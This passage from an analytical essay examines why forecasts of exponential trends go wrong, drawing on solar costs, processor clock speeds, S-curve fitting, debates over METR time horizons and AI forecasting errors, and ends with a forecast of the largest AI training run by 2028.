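Most of the error comes from new shocks at short horizons, but the mistaken drift estimate matters more at long horizons because its contribution grows with the square of the horizon. The table gives the size of a typical error (one standard deviation) for *K* = 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar panels.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 33 past changes |
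|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 5 | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| 10 | 2.3× | 1.7× |
| 20 | 4.5× | 2.3× |

These figures are somewhat too small because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond ignored this, they predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. A version of the model that accounts for these runs matched the errors well.

They tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Further ahead, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, although few of the records were long enough to test this. Extending past trends therefore didn't systematically underestimate progress.

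This doesn't contradict the solar record. The energy modellers expected costs to fall much more slowly than in the past, so they could be too pessimistic even though the long-run trend didn't speed up much. Extending the 10% yearly decline from 2010 would have given a 65% fall by 2020, much closer to the actual 80% than the models' average forecast of 23%.

The model also allows for the possibility that a trend will fail. Farmer and Lafond expected solar panels to keep getting cheaper by about 10% a year, but still gave about a 5% chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

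### Trends that stopped

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, grew exponentially for decades. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, an average increase of 29% a year. At that rate, processors would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year reached about 6 gigahertz.

Heat ended the growth in clock speed. Engineers had been able to lower the voltage as transistors shrank, which limited the heat from faster switching. By the mid-2000s they couldn't lower it much further without the transistors leaking too much current. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004. But the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and chip makers used the extra transistors to add processor cores. A forecast of computing based on transistor counts would have been far more accurate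 than one based on clock speed, although both trends looked equally reliable before 2004.

Airliner speeds rose quickly until the late 1950s and then levelled off. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 kilometres per hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. If speeds had kept growing at that rate of nearly 5% a year, they would have reached about 20,000 kilometres per hour in 2026, but most airliners still fly at around 900. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster takes much more fuel. Concorde carried passengers at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, but few airlines bought it. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's planned supersonic airliner in 1971.

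The cost of nuclear power rose, although forecasters expected it to fall. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The first commercial plant opened two years later, and since then the cost of nuclear electricity has generally risen by a factor of two or three, according to Farmer and Lafond. They cite research showing that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The cost of building coal plants fell for much of the twentieth century but began rising around 1980.

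Nuclear energy production grew exponentially before levelling off. Way and colleagues note that in the 1970s it grew about as fast as solar and wind energy have grown recently, but they argue that solar and wind differ because their costs have fallen consistently. That is a good reason to expect their growth to last longer, but the growth curves alone wouldn't have shown this difference.

### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

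Successful technologies usually spread along an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off as the market fills. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

*y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the time when the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before *t*₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is approximately:

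*y* ≈ *L*e^(−*kt*₀) × e^(*kt*)

This is an ordinary exponential. From early data, we can estimate its growth rate *k* and its starting level *L*e^(−*kt*₀), but not the ceiling *L* and the halfway point *t*₀ separately. A curve with a ceiling ten times as high has the same starting level if it reaches its halfway point (ln 10)/*k* years later. The two curves look almost identical until the one with the lower ceiling starts to level off.

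The percentage by which the logistic curve is below the exponential always equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, it is only 5% below the exponential. The table shows this for a quantity that starts at about 1 and initially doubles every year.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
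| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

If the yearly figures vary by 10% at random, the three curves are hard to tell apart in year 3. By year 10, the exponential is eleven times as high as the lower S-curve. Training compute varies far more than 10% between systems of the same age, so its past growth is very weak evidence of where a ceiling might be. Better evidence has to come from outside the series, such as estimates of chip production and power.

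Forecasters who assume an S-curve can also underestimate growth. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that standard methods tend to underestimate the curve's ceiling from early data, even when 30% of the curve is visible. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that growth will slow but still greatly underestimate its total.

Wagenvoort also developed a forecasting method based on 120 historical growth curves. Its median forecast for solar energy is roughly 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, compared with about 2,800 in 2025. Even though solar power is one of the best-documented technologies, the 90% interval runs from 13,000 to 470,000, a 36-fold range. The median is higher than in nearly all the scenarios in the latest major UN climate report. His forecast for wind, however, is below many of the report's targets, so the scenarios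 weren't too low for every fast-growing technology.

### Trends that people remember

Studying only trends that lasted makes careful forecasters look too pessimistic. Suppose half of all growing technologies will double their output over some period and half will stall, and nobody can tell in advance which is which. A forecaster who predicts 1.5× growth for each is right on average. But if researchers later study only the technologies that doubled, every forecast they examine will be 25% too low.

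The cost studies have this problem to some extent. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and sugar. They judged this from each technology's full record, including the years they then tried to forecast. Someone forecasting at the time couldn't have known which costs would keep falling. Their finding of little bias therefore applies to technologies whose costs did fall significantly, and including the others might have shown that extrapolation was too optimistic.

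The available data also overrepresent successful technologies. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken records, which excludes products that companies abandoned sooner. Many of the chemical series in Farmer and Lafond's data come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil shock raised the cost of raw materials. Way and colleagues think the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

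People also remember unusual forecasts more than accurate ones. According to pv magazine, a study of every World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022 found that the IEA's projections were largely accurate for total energy demand but much too low for solar power. The solar chart became famous, but few people have reason to share a chart of accurate demand forecasts.

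## Why do forecasts of exponential trends go wrong?

At least six explanations could account for the misses. They predict different patterns of error, so the record can help to separate them.

| Explanation | Predicted direction of error | Where errors should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking in yearly additions | too low | fast growth, long horizons |
| A small error in the growth factor | either | long horizons |
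| Overlooking a second factor | too low, if that factor is growing | forecasts built on one input |
| Expecting growth to slow | too low while the trend lasts | after steep growth or an apparent pause |
| Caution and incentives | whichever suits the forecaster | public forecasts |
| Badly posed questions | either | single questions, even at short horizons |

### Thinking in yearly additions

Forecasters who think linearly expect next year's increase to match last year's. Raising their starting point doesn't help, because they assume the same constant increase from the new level. The IEA's solar scenarios fit this pattern closely.

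An even simpler mistake is to assume that nothing will change. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter from a forecasting course, gives the example of early COVID-19 cases. Most people would have agreed that cases would rise, but they still pictured the future as unchanged.

In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave lower forecasts of training costs similarly started from the cost of existing projects and applied a modest multiplier, according to the written reasons that Hadshar collected. One team's median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $25 million, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025.

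This explanation doesn't fit the 2021 forecasts for MATH, because those forecasters expected scores to rise by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year. It also can't explain an overestimate made while growth continues, such as the one in AI 2027.

### Small errors in the growth factor

Suppose a forecaster assumes growth of 3× a year when the truth is 5×. After five years the forecast is too low by a factor of:

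(5/3)⁵ = 3,125 / 243 ≈ 13

If the forecaster assumes 5× and the truth is 3×, the forecast is 13 times too high.

| Years ahead | Growth at 5× a year | Growth at 3× a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 125 | 27 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 243 | 13 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 59,049 | 165 |

The two errors are the same size in logarithms, but after five years one forecast is 92% too low and the other is almost 1,200% too high. Scoring forecasts by percentage error therefore penalises overestimates much more than equally large underestimates.

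The same arithmetic applies to METR's time horizon. *METR Time Horizons* contrasts the original doubling time of seven months with about 3.5 months for recent models. These doubling times correspond to growth of 3.3× and 10.8× a year, so a forecast that used the older rate while the newer one held would be about 11 times too low after two years.

Errors in the growth factor fit more of the recorded misses than any other explanation does, including both OpenAI's trend, which was too steep, and the trend for large-scale systems, which was too shallow. But such errors only explain how a miss grows over time. They don't explain why the forecaster chose the wrong factor, or why a sudden jump like the one on MATH in 2022 occurs.

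### A second factor that multiplies the first

Cotra's 2020 report is the clearest example. Her forecast for the size of the largest training run was close, but she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve 1.3× a year, when the actual rate was about 3×. That error alone makes the forecast of effective compute 65 times too low after five years.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error to Cotra's main source, a study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet's accuracy at classifying images. That amount fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Cotra lowered the rate because she expected slower progress on AI that could transform the economy, which researchers couldn't optimise for directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. If she had kept the 1.7× rate, the five-year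 error would have been a factor of 17 instead of 65.

More recent estimates agree more closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, according to which the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every six to eight months.

Correcting the growth rates wouldn't necessarily have fixed Cotra's dates for transformative AI. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part is estimating how much compute such a system needs. That number is still unknown.

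Forecasters can also overestimate a trend if they overlook a factor whose growth later slows. One such factor was the number of graphics cards used for training, which jumped early on from a few to many and contributed to OpenAI's 2018 trend. But overlooked factors explain little about the IEA's scenarios, since those projected solar capacity itself.

### Reasonable expectations of a slowdown

Many low forecasts had sensible reasons behind them. Tournament participants observed that the cost of the largest training run had stayed near $10 million for several years. One noted that, on OpenAI's old trend, a single run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of the biggest companies. Others pointed to spending cuts at Meta and Google, and to the Chinchilla results, which suggested that developers lacked enough text to train much larger models. One participant expected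 less compute in the near term and a GPT-4 not much larger than Chinchilla, but GPT-4 took about 36 times as much compute to train as Chinchilla did.

The argument about the $200 billion run correctly ruled out growth of 11.5× a year, but not growth of 4× or 5×.

Cotra also built a slowdown into her model. She assumed that spending on the largest run would double every six months until 2025, then reach $100 billion by 2040, which implies a doubling about every two years. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she then assumed that growth would slow further until spending reached a cap of 1% of GDP. Her low growth rate after 2025 was therefore a deliberate assumption about what companies could afford, not a failure to account for compounding.

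Forecasters who expect a slowdown are sometimes right, as they would have been about processor clock speeds in 2004. But this expectation can't explain forecasts that were too high.

### Schrittwieser's argument

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published an essay called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He argued that people were repeating a mistake from the first weeks of COVID-19, when many ignored a threat that was obvious from the trend. In his view, people saw AI models make errors and concluded that the models would never match human workers, or they noticed little difference between two successive models and concluded that progress had stalled.

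Schrittwieser pointed instead to METR's time horizon and to GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals on realistic work tasks. Both had improved so consistently that he thought a sudden stop would be very surprising. He extended the trends and predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts in many industries by the end of 2026.

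On METR's measure, the first prediction seems to have come true early. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). But the time horizon doesn't measure quite what he predicted. According to METR (2026), it isn't the length of time an AI system can work independently, and many people overstate its precision. A model also fails half the tasks at its time horizon.

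His comparison with COVID-19 also has a weakness, because growth in American cases slowed within weeks.

### Replies to the extrapolation

Some critics doubt the measurements. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human comparison times come from a very small, biased sample. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 took place between time horizons of one and four hours, a range for which METR had only 14 tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis praise much of the technical work but reject generalizing from software tasks to most cognitive work.

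These are good reasons to doubt the exact doubling time and to be careful about applying it to other jobs. They are weaker evidence against the speed-up itself, because the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024.

In the most formal reply, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. Their curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

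A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection point in June 2025, when the best models had time horizons of one and a half to two hours, puts the ceiling at three to four hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours by mid-January 2026, but it isn't among the 15 models. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours.

The way Ge and colleagues fitted the curve helps explain their result. They minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself, while METR fitted a line to its logarithm. An error of 10% at 160 minutes is 16 minutes, several times GPT-4's entire time horizon, so the latest few AI models largely determined the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and that they tested their statistical models only on the data used to fit them.

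Their second model is more interesting. It multiplies a sigmoid for the abilities of the basic language model by a term containing another sigmoid for reasoning. In a simplified version with *k* technologies, ability at time *x* is:

*f*(*x*) = *σ*(*x* − *α*) × *σ*(*x* − 2*α*) × … × *σ*(*x* − *kα*)

Here *σ* is the sigmoid function and *α* is the gap between successive inflection points. Early on, every sigmoid grows exponentially, so *f* grows as e^(*kx*). As each technology levels off, the growth rate falls by about one, and *f* stops growing after the last one levels off. An apparently exponential trend can therefore depend on continued breakthroughs.

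This model, when fitted to METR's data, put the inflection point for basic abilities in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its projections stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026, so Opus 4.6 isn't strong evidence against it. The researchers present it as a plausible alternative and leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* answers that a trend's eventual end says little about when it will end. Its examples of slowdowns predicted too early are United Nations birth-rate projections, the solar outlooks and the sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues. Someone who knows nothing else about a trend, it argues, should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If it has lasted *t* years, the chance that it lasts another *s* years is:

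*t* / (*t* + *s*)

For AI progress since 2019, that gives a 78% chance of another two years.

The essay's three examples aren't a fair sample, since they were chosen because the slowdown came late or hadn't come. In 2004, after clock speeds had grown for 26 years, the rule would also have given them a 93% chance of growing for another two. The rule is a reasonable starting point for somebody with no other information, but known limits on chips and power should count for more.

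A reader commenting on *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* makes a good case for including a ceiling in the model anyway. Every exponential forecast of this kind eventually fails, but the forecast doesn't indicate when or why. A forecaster who states a ceiling can at least learn which assumption was wrong.

### Caution and incentives

Forecasters have a reason to publish lower numbers, because predicting enormous growth may make them look foolish. Cotra's experience shows how this pressure could work. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Other forecasters, including some she considered more bullish than herself, told her this seemed a bit high. By March she thought 10% was about right again.

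Incentives can also push forecasts up. Schrittwieser's employer benefits if investors expect rapid progress. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, which forecast continued growth. These incentives don't make either forecast wrong. Critics of AI companies have incentives too, because they have audiences to please.

Apparently no study has compared AI forecasters' private and public estimates, so the size of this effect is unknown. It can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Steinhardt's contest could win money for accuracy and had little to lose by predicting fast progress, but they still greatly underestimated MATH scores.

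### Badly posed questions

The tournament's question about the price of computing referred participants to an outdated Wikipedia article. In one team, five of the eight forecasters used faulty data. Many participants predicted prices for 2024 that were higher than the industry had already achieved. This error came from faulty data rather than from misjudging exponential growth, though it would look like pessimism about technology in a table of results.

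A question about training efficiency had a different fault, because the answer depended on whether progress was reported as well as whether it occurred. Participants had to forecast how much the compute needed to match AlexNet would fall, as recorded in a table that researchers rarely updated. One participant gave a low forecast partly to allow for long periods without a new entry. Another noted that nobody had submitted a result to the table's public page.

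Forecasts for MATH and MMLU were far off even though the questions had clear scores and dates. Faulty questions can explain odd results on particular topics, but not these errors.

### How forecasters explain their own errors

Cotra's account of her 2026 forecast mostly supports the growth-factor explanation. When she made the forecast in January, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case the faster recent pace was the true trend. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

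*I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) explains why Opus 4.6 changed the author's mind within weeks. She doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and ten months of progress remained in the year. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

That is more than even the fast trend implies, since five hours doubling every 3.5 months would reach only about 54 hours in a year. Cotra's other reason is that long projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour bug fix, but they can split up a month of programming. An AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much larger projects in pieces. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project could take two months.

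Other forecasters report similar surprises. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two new models that performed well above its author's expectations. He raised those expectations, and Opus 4.6 still exceeded them. Repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that he hadn't adjusted enough. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, by a critic of arguments based on straight lines on graphs, has a note added in 2026 saying that he seemed to have been wrong.

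The AI Futures Project has made errors in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* says that over the previous three to five months, coding agents had improved faster than its forecasters expected. A poor estimate of the current growth rate, followed by a correction, fits this record better than a fixed tendency to underestimate exponentials.

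### A forecast for 2028

A forecast of training compute needs a precise question, such as how much compute Epoch AI estimates went into the largest training run for any model released by July 2028, counting compute the same way as for Grok 4.

The first step in forecasting an exponential trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the data. GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, FLAN 137B, PaLM, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Grok 3 and Grok 4 each set a record for training compute when they appeared. The line fitted to these eight runs corresponds to growth of 4.8× a year and, when extended, reaches 6.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in July 2028.

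The next step is to split the run into factors and check whether the chips will exist.

| Factor | Central assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2027 | 100 million H100-equivalents | 16 million at the end of 2025, growing 2.5× a year |
| Largest developer's share | 15% | OpenAI had about 11%, and leading developers' shares are rising |
| Share of its chips used for the run | one third | a judgement, allowing for users and experiments |
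| Length of the run | 180 days | between Llama 3.1's 78 days and the limit of about 260 |
| Output of one H100 in that time | 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 40% utilisation, 16-bit arithmetic |

The first three factors give 5 million H100-equivalents, so:

5 × 10⁶ × 6.2 × 10²¹ ≈ 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is half the trend line's value and corresponds to growth of 4× a year from Grok 4. It is a better central value because the trend line ignores the supply of chips. Even so, the run would need more chips than Meta's planned Hyperion site would hold, so the developer would probably have to split it between sites. If Grok 4 cost about $950 million and performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49× a year, the run would cost about $18 billion.

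Growth could be as slow as 2.5× a year, the current pace for new chip capacity, or as fast as 6×, the top of Epoch AI's interval for frontier language models. Those rates give 8 × 10²⁷ and 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The eventual estimate of the run's compute could also be wrong by a factor of two or three. If the two errors are independent, the range widens to about a factor of five either way. The error in the growth rate compounds each year, while the measurement error stays about the same size.

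| Largest run by | Central value (FLOP) | Approximate 80% range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ |
| July 2027 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁸ |
| July 2028 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁹ |

The 80% figure is a judgement, because no past series shows how often such ranges turn out to be correct. Training at the top of the 2028 range would cost around $85 billion, so reaching it would require either extraordinary spending or much cheaper training, for instance with 8-bit arithmetic.

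Epoch AI puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years, so most of the sites for a run in early 2028 should already be under construction. That makes some signs of a slowdown visible well before July 2028:

- growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips stays below 2× a year for four quarters
- Hyperion and comparable sites open more than six months late
- Epoch AI finds no run above 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2027, despite having estimates for most leading developers' models

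The condition on the last sign matters because developers may stop disclosing enough information for an estimate. A run above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by July 2027 would instead show that the forecast was too low.
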